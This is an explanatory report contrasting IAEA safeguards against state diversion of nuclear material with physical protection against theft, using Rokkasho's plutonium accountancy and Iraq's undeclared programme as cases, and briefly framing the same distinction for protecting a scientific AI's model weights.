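# Nuclear safeguards against diversion by states, physical protection against theft, and what each implies for guarding a powerful scientific AI

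## Two regimes for the same material

Governments use two separate systems to keep civil nuclear material out of bombs. Under safeguards, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that a state has not diverted its own material to weapons. Under physical protection, states and plant operators use guards, fences, locks and staff checks to stop people from stealing the material or sabotaging the plant. The two systems often run in the same building and cover the same containers, but their adversaries differ, and a measure that works well against one can be useless against the other.

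Both systems exist because of fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that can sustain a bomb's chain reaction. Friess, Kütt and colleagues note in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024* that every kind of nuclear explosive needs it, from the simplest fission bomb to the hydrogen bomb. Both forms are hard to obtain. Only seven in every thousand atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs, so a weapon maker must first concentrate it in an enrichment plant. Uranium counts as highly enriched when it is at least 20 percent uranium-235. Weapon-grade uranium is about 90 percent, and the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb was about 80 percent. Plutonium has to be made in reactors, where atoms of the more common isotope uranium-238 absorb neutrons and then decay. A reprocessing plant must then separate it chemically from the radioactive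 used fuel.

For a state, getting fissile material is the "most important, and the most difficult, step" in making a weapon, according to *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation* (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, 2019), a safeguards textbook that the US government commissioned. *Nuclear Terrorism Threats* (2024), an assessment by the US National Academies, concludes that getting enough fissile material is also still the largest barrier to terrorists making an improvised bomb. Expertise is a lower barrier. As early as 1977, an advisory office of the US Congress thought that a small group could possibly design a crude device if somebody supplied the material. The device would be unreliable and its yield unpredictable, but in a large city it could still kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people.

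Fissile material is diverted when its lawful holder uses it for a forbidden purpose, and stolen when someone with no right to it takes it. The physical act may be the same in both cases, but the holder authorises a diversion, so guards who would shoot at a thief would open the gate to a lorry sent by their own ministry.

### Who verifies and who guards

Safeguards rest on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Each state keeps accounts of its material and reports them to the IAEA, whose inspectors check that they are correct and complete. According to the IAEA's overview, the inspectors work mainly through material accountancy,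 which means measuring and recording material so that any loss shows up in the accounts, backed up by seals and cameras. Many states have also accepted an extra agreement called an Additional Protocol, which strengthens the inspectors' powers to look for undeclared material and activities.

Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) describe safeguards as essentially a verification system, and the IAEA does not guard the material it verifies. Johnston and Maerli (2003), in *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards*, stress that the agency neither protects nor owns any substantial amount of nuclear material, and that it relies on each state's own accounting system for the first count.

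Under the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, the main treaty on guarding such material, responsibility for protection within a state now "rests entirely with that State" (reprinted in *Nuclear Security*, a chapter of the NPT Briefing Book, 2026). Each state should place the prime responsibility on its licence holders, the companies or institutes that run the plants. The IAEA issues recommendations and sends help to states that ask for it.

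The two systems also cover very different amounts of material. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from the independent International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), estimates that the world had about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025. On its figures, the IAEA has roughly 4 tonnes of the uranium and 50 tonnes of the plutonium under safeguards, together 3 percent of the total. Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, covers another 103 tonnes in France. These figures exclude the large amount of safeguarded material that could not go straight into a bomb, such as ordinary reactor fuel. More than two thirds of the total is in weapons or available for them. A state with a declared arsenal has little reason to divert civil material in secret, so the low coverage matters less for diversion than the 3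 percent suggests. It matters more for theft, because a thief could use military uranium as well as any other, and physical protection therefore has to cover the whole stock. The Convention excludes military material, whose protection depends on the state that owns it.

The people who work on safeguards seldom mix with those who work on physical protection. Findlay (2024), in *Integrating Nuclear Security Dialogue into the Broader Non-Proliferation Regime*, describes separate communities of diplomats, officials and technical experts, one concerned with inspections and the other, at least at first, with "guns, guards, and gates". Safeguards take the largest share of the IAEA's budget and are the most mature system of multilateral arms control verification that states have devised. Findlay judges that measures against theft do not qualify as verification. The separation is useful because protection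 against theft is treated as a technical matter, and diplomats have worked to keep disputes over the NPT out of it. But it also leaves gaps in what each side studies. Rosenthal and colleagues, for example, call nuclear terrorism one of the most important nuclear issues in the world but leave it out of their textbook because they consider it not directly linked to their subject.

### Four instruments

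The law grew in stages, with the rules on diversion well ahead of those on theft.

- 1970: The NPT enters into force. The NPT Briefing Book's *Editorial Preface* (2026) counts 191 parties, among them North Korea, whose withdrawal in 2003 remains in legal dispute.
- 1980: The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material opens for signature. It takes effect in 1987 and deals mainly with material in international transport.
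- 2004: The UN Security Council adopts Resolution 1540, which requires every state to keep weapons of mass destruction and related materials from non-state actors.
- 2005: The Convention's parties agree an amendment that extends it to nuclear facilities and to material in domestic use, storage and transport. The IAEA dates its entry into force to May 2016, and by April 2025 it had 138 parties.

The NPT is under strain, although its parties' legal duties continue. The May 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, as the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports. A dispute over Iran's nuclear programme blocked the final attempt to agree on one.

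Resolution 1540 came out of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Ahlström writes in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* that proliferation to non-state actors was not on the international agenda before then, even though a religious sect had released nerve agent in Tokyo in 1995. The UN Security Council closed part of the gap by adopting *Resolution 1540* (2004) under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which makes its decisions binding on all members, whichever treaties they have joined. States must account for sensitive materials, secure them and maintain "appropriate effective physical protection measures", along with border and export controls. The text makes no exception for military stocks. It defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", which is very nearly the line between theft and diversion. It does not change the IAEA's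 responsibilities.

The resolution applies broadly but is weakly enforced. It does not define "appropriate" or "effective", and the committee that oversees it relies on what states choose to report. By March 2026, 185 states had submitted a first report, according to *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council. The committee's expert group had six of its planned nine members, and the United States and Russia disagreed over how tightly the committee should direct the group. A full review is due by December 2027, and the committee's mandate runs to November 2032, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2663*.

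### One word with two meanings

American sources also use "safeguards" in a second sense. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civil nuclear plants, gives both senses in its glossary. Its *Safeguards* entry covers programmes to control and account for nuclear material, together with security equipment and forces, then adds that the IAEA uses the word for verifying peaceful-use commitments. The NRC's *Nuclear Security and Safeguards* page explains "safeguards and security" as guarding against theft and sabotage, and that definition does not mention cheating by states. The US Department of Energy (2021) calls the IAEA's work "international safeguards".

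Johnston and Maerli found American usage inconsistent. In the phrase "security and safeguards", "security" means guards and barriers, and "safeguards" means control and accounting. Elsewhere, "domestic safeguards" covers all of these, under the heading of material protection, control and accounting. A reader who hears that a plant is "under safeguards" may therefore suppose that the IAEA is keeping thieves out of it. It is clearer to reserve "safeguards" for the IAEA's verification of states, and to call the American activities physical protection and accounting.

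### How far the two tasks differ

Johnston led a team at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, that looked for weaknesses in security devices. Maerli studied proliferation at the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs. Their article compares the two tasks attribute by attribute, and the rows below give the points that matter most for choosing defences. The inspected country is the host state, and the plant operates on its territory and under its authority.

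| | Physical protection and domestic accounting | IAEA safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | The state that owns the plant, or the plant's staff on its orders | An international inspectorate |
| Adversary | Thieves, spies, saboteurs, terrorists or blackmailers, perhaps with an insider's help; their identity is usually unknown | The host state |
| Adversary's resources | Usually modest | Those of a whole nation, with its nuclear scientists and experts in covert entry, electronics and encryption |
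| Building and cameras | The defender owns both | The adversary owns the building, and the inspectors' cameras hang on its walls, often with no inspector present |
| Secrecy or openness | Guard numbers, alarm response times and transport dates stay secret | The host state can insist on understanding and approving every device |
| Speed of response | Seconds to minutes | Months may pass before detection, and long analysis follows |
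| Penalty for being caught | Injury, prison or death | Little risk for officials who cheat on orders; the state may bargain its way out of sanctions |

The row on resources needs care. Johnston and Maerli write that a state can muster a million to a billion times more people and money than an individual or small group. They get that ratio from group size alone, so it doesn't show what a government would spend on deceiving inspectors. They also concede, in a note, that powerful criminals or another state may be exceptions to the rule that thieves are weak. The second exception is a big one because their list of people whom a plant must keep out includes spies, who may have a foreign government's budget.

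An insider, someone with authorised access who helps in a theft, is usually betraying the country, while an engineer who hides a diversion from inspectors is usually obeying it. Screening staff for loyalty therefore does nothing against diversion and might even help to conceal it. Inspectors also have more incentive than plant guards to report problems, because finding them is their job and they can expect credit for it, while a guard who reports a weakness embarrasses the supervisor who receives the report. However, accusing a state has diplomatic consequences, and Johnston and Maerli expect an accusation to need much stronger evidence than a report of a broken lock.

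Their practical complaint was that the IAEA had long adopted, with little or no change, devices that Americans had designed for American plants. Their examples included two seals, the metal cup seal and the T-1, which show whether someone has opened a container but do not keep anyone out. Staff at the US national laboratories maintained that they had modified both seals for the IAEA, but Johnston's team examined the "customised" versions and found the changes very minor.

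In an American plant, whoever attaches the seal also controls the room, so a thief has to get past the fence and the guards to reach it and then has little time. In an inspected state, the state controls the room, and it is the party the seal is meant to catch. Its specialists can work on the seal undisturbed between inspections. The state may refuse to let foreigners handle its containers, in which case its own staff attach the seal while the inspectors watch. It can also demand to know how a device works, so the design cannot depend on secrecy. Because the host controls the site, Johnston and Maerli also objected to the IAEA's practice of leaving instruments and calibration standards unattended in the plants it inspects. They scorned a proposal to use the security fences at Russian nuclear sites to help monitor a treaty with Russia, because the Russians own the fences. Lending devices also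 carries a risk for the United States, because foreign governments may learn from them how it protects its own material.

The argument is persuasive for seals, cameras and fences, although Johnston and Maerli cite no case in which a host state defeated a borrowed seal. It is weaker for measuring instruments. They grant that some equipment may be useful for both tasks, and their examples of borrowed technology include gamma-ray and neutron measurements and calorimetry, which measures the heat that plutonium gives off. That heat is the same whoever measures it, so an inspectorate can borrow the method if it finds its own way to make sure that the host state has not altered the instrument, the calibration sample or the readings. Johnston and Maerli's warning against "uncritically" reusing tools is consistent with this, but their broader claim that sharing monitoring equipment to save time and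 money is in general a dubious idea goes further than their examples support.

Johnston and Maerli acknowledge that in a domestic plant, too, the person who attaches or inspects a seal may be disloyal, and that no seal then available could expose a dishonest installer. Such a person has some of the host state's advantages, including time alone with the equipment. A seal good enough for use in an inspected state would therefore be worth having in a domestic plant, and borrowing from international safeguards for domestic use looks more sensible than the reverse, which they attacked. The plant would still need an alarm as well, because a seal may not be inspected until weeks after a theft.

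Johnston and Maerli mention another possible overlap between the two regimes, an agreement among states on minimum standards of domestic protection, and note that none existed. The 2005 amendment has since supplied a loose version, with principles that states must apply as far as is "reasonable and practicable". The two tasks remain separate, but a single plant must still do both at once without either interfering with the other, and both rely on the same accounting records. If an employee removes plutonium without the government's knowledge, the state's declaration to the IAEA becomes false although the state has not cheated. Johnston and Maerli assign that case to domestic protection, but either system could reveal the missing material.

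The same division between theft and misuse applies to a scientific AI, which is built to explain and predict, and which answers questions without pursuing goals of its own. Its model weights, the numbers that training produces, store what it has learned, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Its custodian is whoever lawfully holds and controls it, whether a company, a laboratory or a state, as a plant operator is the custodian of the plutonium in its vault. Is the greater danger that outsiders or employees will copy the weights, or that the custodian, or the government with power over it, will misuse the system?

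## One plutonium plant, two kinds of alarm

A reprocessing plant faces risks of both diversion and theft, and plutonium is hardest to count there. Used reactor fuel arrives as solid assemblies, each with its own identification number. Machines cut up the assemblies, acid dissolves the fuel, and chemical columns separate the plutonium from the uranium and the waste. The plutonium flows as a liquid through sealed cells full of tanks and pipes before it becomes a powder that workers can pack, weigh and store.

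Japan designed its Rokkasho plant, in the north of the country, to treat 800 tonnes of fuel a year. Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, call putting it under inspection the largest challenge the IAEA had faced. They also report that a small German plant at Karlsruhe produced about 300 kg of plutonium a year from about 30 tonnes of fuel. At the same ratio, Rokkasho would produce about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year at full design capacity. The plant is still unfinished. Its completion date has slipped repeatedly, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026), which reproduces a Japan Times article.

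### From the plant's records to the inspectors

Japan accepts IAEA inspection, as the NPT requires, under a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Such agreements follow a model text from 1972, INFCIRC/153.

The state must first set up its own system of accounting and control. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority traces the Japanese system to 1972, when the country founded a Nuclear Material Control Center to support it. The state then gives the IAEA the design of each plant, including the routes nuclear material takes through it. The current IAEA safeguards glossary (2022) describes the next steps. The agency uses the design to mark out material balance areas, zones in which the operator can determine what enters, what leaves and what is there. The operator records every batch, in grams of plutonium, and the state reports each change in stock to the IAEA. From time to time the operator also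 takes a physical inventory, listing and measuring all the nuclear material in the area. Inspectors compare the records with the state's reports, count and weigh items, and take samples for their own analysis.

Inspectors cannot measure everything again at each visit. An intact seal on a container, or camera footage of an undisturbed store, lets them rely on the last measurement. According to an IAEA brochure (2020), the agency had 24,800 seals and 1,563 cameras in place worldwide in 2018, and it deploys about 275 inspectors.

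Ehinger and Johnson count about 70 camera systems and more than 50 measuring or monitoring systems at Rokkasho alone. Twelve cameras cover the fuel ponds from above. Six underwater cameras show whether transport casks leave the unloading bays empty and whether anyone is shielding the radiation detectors, which indicate whether fuel is moving in or out.

The inspectors also had to check the plant before it began operating. They judged a little under 100 of the hundreds of vessels in the design relevant to safeguards and took part in calibrating them. One of these is the tank that receives the dissolved fuel, where the plant makes its first accurate measurement of the plutonium. The Japanese had built an exact copy of this tank at a demonstration facility, but a serious flaw still emerged only during commissioning. The plant calculates how much liquid the tank holds from the pressure of air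 bubbling through tubes, and sheaths around those tubes were trapping the air and distorting the readings. The operator had to cut the sheaths away, at great cost.

The inspected state controls the building that houses all this equipment, and Johnston and Maerli objected to borrowed seals for the same reason. To save money and space, an international group of experts advised the IAEA to share instruments with the operator and the Japanese authorities. The IAEA therefore uses the operator's system for drawing samples, but it had to add its own device to track each sample bottle and confirm that the liquid comes from the right tank. It also runs an on-site laboratory jointly with Japan. Inspectors normally have to withhold their measurements from the operator and the state until the operator has declared its own figures, so that the operator cannot adjust its declaration to match. Ehinger and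 Johnson found sharing difficult and expensive, and recommend separate instruments wherever possible.

### What counts as diversion

A shortfall in the plant's accounts would not by itself put Japan in breach of its agreement. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, finds it surprising that the two key legal terms, "diversion" and "non-compliance", had no accepted definitions. He takes diversion to mean using nuclear material for a purpose that the agreement prohibits, which under the NPT means nuclear weapons. This can be established without proof that the material was physically moved. The ban also covers material that the state never declared, but finding such material takes other methods, which are discussed later with the cases of Iraq and Iran.

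INFCIRC/153 tasks the IAEA with detecting diversion to weapons "or for purposes unknown". Carlson considers the last phrase essential because inspectors are unlikely to find a finished weapon. But he does not think an unexplained gap is enough to establish diversion. He applies the usual standard in international fact-finding, the balance of probabilities, so the evidence must show that diversion is more likely than not. If the state offers a reasonable explanation, the IAEA has to investigate it seriously.

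Under the model agreement, the IAEA's Board of Governors may report a state to the UN Security Council if the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". A state that refuses to cooperate can therefore be in non-compliance even if nobody establishes where its plutonium went. Carlson counts six findings of non-compliance, against Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. South Korea and Egypt had also failed to declare nuclear material or activities, but the Board did not find them in non-compliance, though it called their breaches very serious. Carlson concludes that non-compliance means a material breach, one that defeats the purpose of the agreement.

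The IAEA revised its glossary four months after Carlson's paper. The 2001 edition had described diversion under these agreements as the undeclared removal of declared material from a safeguarded facility, which he thought too narrow. The IAEA now defines it as using material "required to be safeguarded" for prohibited purposes, which is close to his reading. The new entry on non-compliance covers any violation of a state's obligations, so it would include South Korea and Egypt, which Carlson's test would leave out. The glossary has no legal status, and the Board still has to judge each case.

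### The balance and its error

For each balance area and period, the accounts yield one figure for the inspectors to judge, the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg in fuel, sends out 7,900 kg as product and waste, and holds 560 kg at the end. Its MUF is 40 kg. In a store of countable items, the MUF should be zero, and any other figure needs investigating. In a plant that handles liquids or powders, some MUF is normal because every term in the equation has a measurement error. The MUF can even be negative, as if the plant had gained plutonium.

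The IAEA compares possible losses with the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material at which it cannot rule out that someone could make one bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and both figures allow for material lost in making the bomb. Rokkasho's 8 tonnes a year would be 1,000 significant quantities.

The inspectors also have to notice a loss in time. The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn diverted material into metal bomb parts, assuming it has already built and tested everything else. The estimate is 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for pure plutonium compounds such as the oxide or nitrate, and one to three months for plutonium still inside used fuel. Inspectors therefore have less time to detect a loss as the material moves through the plant.

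*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes an older rule that detection times should roughly match these conversion times, though the IAEA could accept longer ones in a state it had found free of undeclared material and activities. The current entry on timeliness gives no number of days and refers to periodic checks that let the IAEA conclude that nobody has abruptly diverted a significant quantity during the year. In practice, inspectors at the older Japanese plant at Tokai verified the material in process every month.

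A single annual balance on 8,000 kg of plutonium has a 95 percent chance of revealing a loss only if the loss is at least about 263 kg. The IAEA expects a reprocessing plant's balance to have an error of 1 percent, as one standard deviation, which is 80 kg here, or ten significant quantities. If inspectors accept a false alarm in 5 percent of the years when nothing is missing, and the errors follow the usual bell curve, they must set the alarm at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. A loss of exactly 132 kg would set off the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to make the loss look smaller as larger. To be caught 95 percent of the time, the loss must be another 1.645 standard deviations higher, for a total of about 3.3.

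The same calculation for three plants shows how the problem grows with size. The fuel figures come from Ehinger and Johnson, and the plutonium figures for Tokai and Rokkasho assume the same ratio as at Karlsruhe.

| Plant | Fuel per year | Plutonium per year | One standard deviation | Loss that an annual balance would reliably show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karlsruhe | 30 tonnes | 300 kg | 3 kg | 10 kg, just over 1 significant quantity |
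| Tokai | 100 tonnes | 1,000 kg | 10 kg | 33 kg, about 4 significant quantities |
| Rokkasho | 800 tonnes | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 263 kg, about 33 significant quantities |

The 1 percent figure dates from the 1970s, and a modern plant may do better. But the error would have to fall to about 0.03 percent for an annual balance at Rokkasho to reliably show the loss of 8 kg. Ehinger and Johnson write that everyone involved had always recognised that measurements alone could not detect the diversion of one significant quantity from a plant of this size.

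The calculation also assumes that the operator reports its figures honestly, but a state that diverts plutonium controls the people who write them. The state can take an amount small enough to pass as measurement error, which the IAEA calls diversion into MUF, or it can falsify the records so that they show nothing missing. An MUF of zero is therefore reassuring only if inspectors have checked the figures with their own measurements.

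### Narrowing the gap

One remedy, called near-real-time accountancy, is to close the balance more often, so that less plutonium passes through in each period. If the 1 percent error held for shorter periods, a monthly balance at Rokkasho would have a standard deviation of 6.7 kg and reliably show a loss of about 22 kg. A balance every ten days would lower the reliably detectable loss to 7.3 kg, just under one significant quantity. Sawahata, Ikawa and colleagues (1981) reported in *An integrated Near-Real-Time Materials Accountancy Safeguards system*, based on early work at Tokai, that such a scheme would meet the IAEA's goals for both quantity and time.

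These figures are too optimistic. With 36 balances a year and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each time, an honest plant would have about an 84 percent chance of at least one false alarm a year, if the errors were independent. Raising the threshold to cut that yearly chance to 5 percent raises the detectable loss to about 10 kg. A patient state could also take 1 kg every ten days and have 36 kg by the end of the year, without causing a striking gap in any one balance. The inspectors can look for this by adding up the MUF over the year. If the errors in different periods are independent, they partly cancel out, and the running total would reveal the loss about 85 percent of the time. If the same badly calibrated tank distorts every balance in the same direction, the errors add up, and in the worst case the chance of detection falls to about 12 percent. Real plants will fall between these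 two cases.

Another problem is that some plutonium stays inside the equipment, where nobody can measure it. To close a balance while the plant is running, the operator must still state how much plutonium it contains at a chosen moment. At Tokai, which began operating in 1978, plutonium remained in pipes, pumps, sampling pots, separators and evaporators. This hold-up enlarges the MUF, as diversion would, so a single balance may not distinguish the two. Held-up plutonium can reduce the MUF in a later period, when the liquid flushes it out, whereas diverted plutonium does not come back.

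The IAEA and the operator spent years reducing this uncertainty. They estimated the hold-up from the flow and equipment design, or calculated it from measurements in connected vessels. They also agreed to close the balance when as much plutonium as possible was in calibrated tanks. Studies of near-real-time accountancy began in 1978, but the IAEA did not apply it at Tokai until 1991. A major obstacle was that the operator lacked reliable figures for its own measurement errors. Some plutonium also stayed in the metal tubes left after the fuel had dissolved. The IAEA recommended setting the tubes in cement to make the plutonium impracticable to recover. The operator did not, and the tubes remained under safeguards even though they no longer counted in the plant's stock.

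Karlsruhe had a related problem. Its operator filtered samples before analysing them, so it didn't measure the plutonium in particles of undissolved fuel. That plutonium eventually ended up in the waste and contributed to the MUF, even though nobody was stealing it.

The plan at Rokkasho is to verify the plutonium in process about every ten days, partly because the sampling system cannot draw enough samples at once for a proper monthly check. Smaller, more frequent checks need fewer samples at a time. The operator also built scale models of the extraction columns and the evaporator to learn how to estimate what the real equipment contains.

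Seals, cameras and tank monitors also make it harder to remove plutonium unseen. Sensors track the level and density of the liquid in the tanks, so a transfer out of one tank should match an arrival in the next, and an unexplained drop would stand out. Karlsruhe's inspectors did this by hand, copying readings from the paper charts of 25 tanks. The operator could have falsified one chart, but making many false charts agree would have taken great effort. Cameras and seals are most useful at the two ends of the plant, where the fuel and the finished product can be counted. *Meeting timeliness requirements in reprocessing plants* describes verification there as relatively simple, while the middle, where the material flows, needs methods specific to each plant.

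How far these additions close the gap is debatable. Greenpeace's *Planning for failure* (2004) claimed that Rokkasho's safeguards would be unable to detect "the deliberate diversion or theft of large quantities of plutonium" each year. The arithmetic supports this claim for an annual balance alone. *Near Real Time Accountancy at JNC-1* (2014), a paper for an IAEA symposium, conceded that standard accountancy would not be enough for the four large plutonium plants at the Tokai site. However, the objection is weaker against the full set of measures, because a diverter would have to defeat the sampling, tank monitors and cameras together. It is hard to say how much weaker, because camera coverage is difficult to convert into a probability of detection and Rokkasho has yet to run at full scale. Greenpeace also treats diversion and theft as one problem, although the inspectors' balance is not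 meant to stop theft.

### Counting against thieves

Suppose a technician carries plutonium out of the plant 50 grams at a time. After 160 trips, the technician would have one significant quantity, and no balance in the table above would reliably show the loss. A system against theft has to detect the first 50 grams, preferably before they leave the plant.

Larsen, Crawford and Gibbs, in *Comparison Between Nuclear Material Accounting and Control for Nuclear Security*, explain how the accounting changes when the adversary is a thief rather than a state. Larsen works at the IAEA, and the other two work at Oak Ridge, a US national laboratory. They warn that some states wrongly assume that material under safeguards is already accounted for and controlled well enough for security. IAEA inspectors look for the loss of a significant quantity, and they can treat detection within months as timely.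 A domestic system should detect the removal of grams, and do so much faster.

The two purposes also call for different balance areas. The IAEA has to reach a conclusion about the state but does not have to track down the missing material, so a few large areas suit it, perhaps even one for a whole site. Large areas save inspectors work because the sample they need does not grow in proportion to the stock. A plant looking for a thief needs many small areas, each with one responsible person, so that a loss can be traced to a particular room and a few people. No area should cross a security boundary, and everything that enters or leaves an area must have a measured value in the accounts.

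At Rokkasho, though, small areas and frequent balances would not be enough to detect gram-scale losses. Even a daily balance would cover about 22 kg of plutonium, with a standard deviation of about 220 grams before accounting for the hold-up. An operator also cannot draw a boundary through the middle of an extraction column. To detect gram-scale losses from the liquid part of a large plant, operators have to watch people and exits.

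Larsen and colleagues see these control measures as the biggest difference between the two systems. Under the two-person rule, nobody can remove material alone without timely detection. Staff enter only the areas their jobs require, and different people carry out the separate steps of a process, so no one person can both take plutonium and alter its record. Spot checks between inventories confirm that containers are still in place and intact. Exits have detectors for plutonium and for metal, which a thief might use to block the radiation. These measures work together with guards and barriers. World Nuclear News' *Regulator confirms safety of Japanese reprocessing plant* reports that Japan's regulator also requires reprocessing plants to demonstrate countermeasures against terrorist attack.

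The negotiators of INFCIRC/153 left such controls to the state, and the IAEA held that monitoring them directly was beyond its scope. Larsen and colleagues write that when safeguards deal with control at all, the control is usually a system of licences and permits. A plant could therefore satisfy the inspectors without anyone checking bags at the door.

### Whether one system can supply the other

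Larsen and colleagues conclude that a state with a strong domestic system against theft will also have most of what it needs for its safeguards accounting, but that "the converse is not true." They offer no trial or plant data and base the claim on how the two systems work.

The structure of the accounts supports them. An accountant can add the figures from twenty small areas to get a site total, but cannot tell from the total which room plutonium disappeared from. The first IAEA inspections of a reprocessing plant, at West Valley in New York State in 1969, also fit the claim. Ehinger and Johnson recount that the plant already kept detailed accounts because its contracts with customers depended on how much material it recovered. Power companies usually sent independent agents to watch the measurements. The IAEA adopted much of this practice.

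West Valley also shows the limit of the claim. The IAEA's inspectors mostly watched the operator measure and copied down the readings, and they learned that they needed many more measurements of their own. A domestic system does not supply those, since its designers have no reason to protect the data from the government. The costly parts of Rokkasho's safeguards, such as proving that a sample is genuine or that nobody has altered a sensor, address that problem. Larsen and colleagues word their claim to cover the system that a state uses to prepare its declarations, and they are right about that system. Their argument does not extend to checking whether the declarations are true.

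Some security measures against theft can hinder inspectors. Plants restrict who may see their layout and records, but inspectors need detailed drawings and access at short notice. At Rokkasho, the compromise was to keep the most sensitive design documents on site under both IAEA and Japanese seals.

The second half of the claim is correct for accounts that a state keeps only to satisfy the IAEA. They are too coarse and too slow to stop a theft, and no guard responds to them. But the inspectors' own work can help detect theft by insiders. If an employee took plutonium and falsified the records to hide it, samples that foreigners had taken and analysed might still expose a large or repeated theft after some weeks, though they would not detect or prevent the theft of the first 50 grams.

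A good domestic system also protects the state. If a plant discovers a theft, the state can report it to the IAEA, whose accounting rules have a category of loss that expressly includes theft. If the plant misses the theft, the plutonium becomes part of the MUF, and the government may have to explain the gap to the IAEA, whose task includes detecting diversion "for purposes unknown".

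## Iraq and Iran: when the owner is the threat

At Rokkasho, inspectors know where the plutonium is and can expect the Japanese government to let them in. Before 1991, Iraq enriched uranium in plants it had never declared. Iran has not let inspectors see its most sensitive uranium since June 2025. Each government owned the material, paid its guards and was itself under suspicion.

### Iraq's undeclared plants

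Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969, and its safeguards agreement took effect in 1972. Most of its declared nuclear material was at Tuwaitha, a research centre south-east of Baghdad that had a Soviet research reactor and a small French one, both fuelled with highly enriched uranium. A larger French reactor stood there until Israeli aircraft destroyed it in June 1981. Inspectors came about twice a year, counted the fuel and found nothing missing.

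The inspectors counted the declared material correctly, but they saw only the parts of Tuwaitha that held it. Elsewhere on the site, Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium. They put most of their effort into electromagnetic separation, a method that the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned as inefficient. The machine turns a uranium compound into a beam of charged atoms and bends the beam with a magnet. The lighter uranium-235 atoms follow a tighter curve and land in a separate collector. The process needs a great deal of electricity, but Iraq could make much of the equipment itself, and few exporters in the 1980s were watching for it.

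Iraq planned to install 70 large separators and 20 smaller ones at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. At full capacity they would have made roughly 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, and Iraq was building a second plant of the same design at Ash Sharqat. Another team worked on gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift to the outside. Iraq also irradiated undeclared uranium in the Soviet reactor at Tuwaitha, which was under safeguards, and separated a few grams of plutonium.

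Despite this effort, Iraq produced very little enriched uranium. According to the IAEA's reports to the UN Security Council in the 1990s, the electromagnetic programme produced a little over 1 kg of uranium, with average enrichments of about 3 to 7 percent. This uranium contained less than 100 grams of uranium-235, compared with the 25 kg in a significant quantity.

Routine inspections uncovered none of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, which came to light because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. On 3 April 1991 the Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which obliged Iraq to declare its weapon-usable material and let the IAEA remove it. Iraq at first denied having an enrichment programme. On 28 June, inspectors caught up with a convoy of lorries carrying parts for isotope separators near Fallujah, and Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. Iraq admitted the enrichment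 programme on 7 July, and the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iraq in non-compliance on 18 July.

### The crash programme of 1990–91

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq's leaders also ordered a crash programme to build one bomb from the research reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, which the inspectors were counting. The target date was April 1991. Technicians were to dissolve the fresh and lightly used fuel and recover about 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. The French fuel was enriched to 93 percent uranium-235, but the Soviet fuel was only at 80 percent, so they were to enrich it further in 50 centrifuges.

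The plan relied on the inspection timetable. Inspectors visited in November 1990, found all the fuel in place, and were not due back until the spring. The IAEA assumes that a state needs weeks to turn fresh highly enriched fuel into bomb parts, so several months was long enough in theory. But the April date looks unrealistic, because the recovery line, the centrifuges and an unfinished bomb design would all have had to work at the first attempt. The bombing of Iraq, which began on 17 January 1991, ended the programme before Iraq had recovered a usable amount of uranium from the fuel. The IAEA learned of the plan in August 1995, after Hussein Kamel, the minister who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan.

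Material accountancy could not have given any warning. Until the first fuel went into the acid, the books would have balanced exactly, with zero material unaccounted for (MUF), and the next count would have come after the planned date of the bomb or only just before it. Iraq was also ready to try with less than one significant quantity, which is an IAEA planning figure and not a physical limit. Even if all 25 kg had been French fuel, it would have held about 23 kg of uranium-235, slightly below that figure.

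### What the Additional Protocol changed

Before 1991 the IAEA mostly checked whether a state's declarations were correct and seldom checked whether they were complete. It had the legal right to request a "special inspection" at an undeclared place but hardly ever did. When it requested one in North Korea in 1993, the government refused and announced that it would leave the NPT.

The Board gave inspectors earlier information and wider access. In 1992 it tightened a rule called Code 3.1, which had let a state wait to submit a new plant's design until 180 days before the plant received nuclear material. Under the modified rule, the state must submit the design as soon as it decides to build. In May 1997 the Board approved the model text of the Additional Protocol.

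A state that accepts the protocol must declare much more than its nuclear material. It must describe its uranium mines, every building on its nuclear sites, and its research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even research that uses no nuclear material. It must also report who makes certain equipment, including centrifuge rotors and electromagnetic separators.

Inspectors may go anywhere on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice if they are already there for another inspection. They may also ask to take environmental samples at a place the state has never mentioned. If the state cannot let them in there, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them in some other way. The state can shield commercial or military secrets during a visit.

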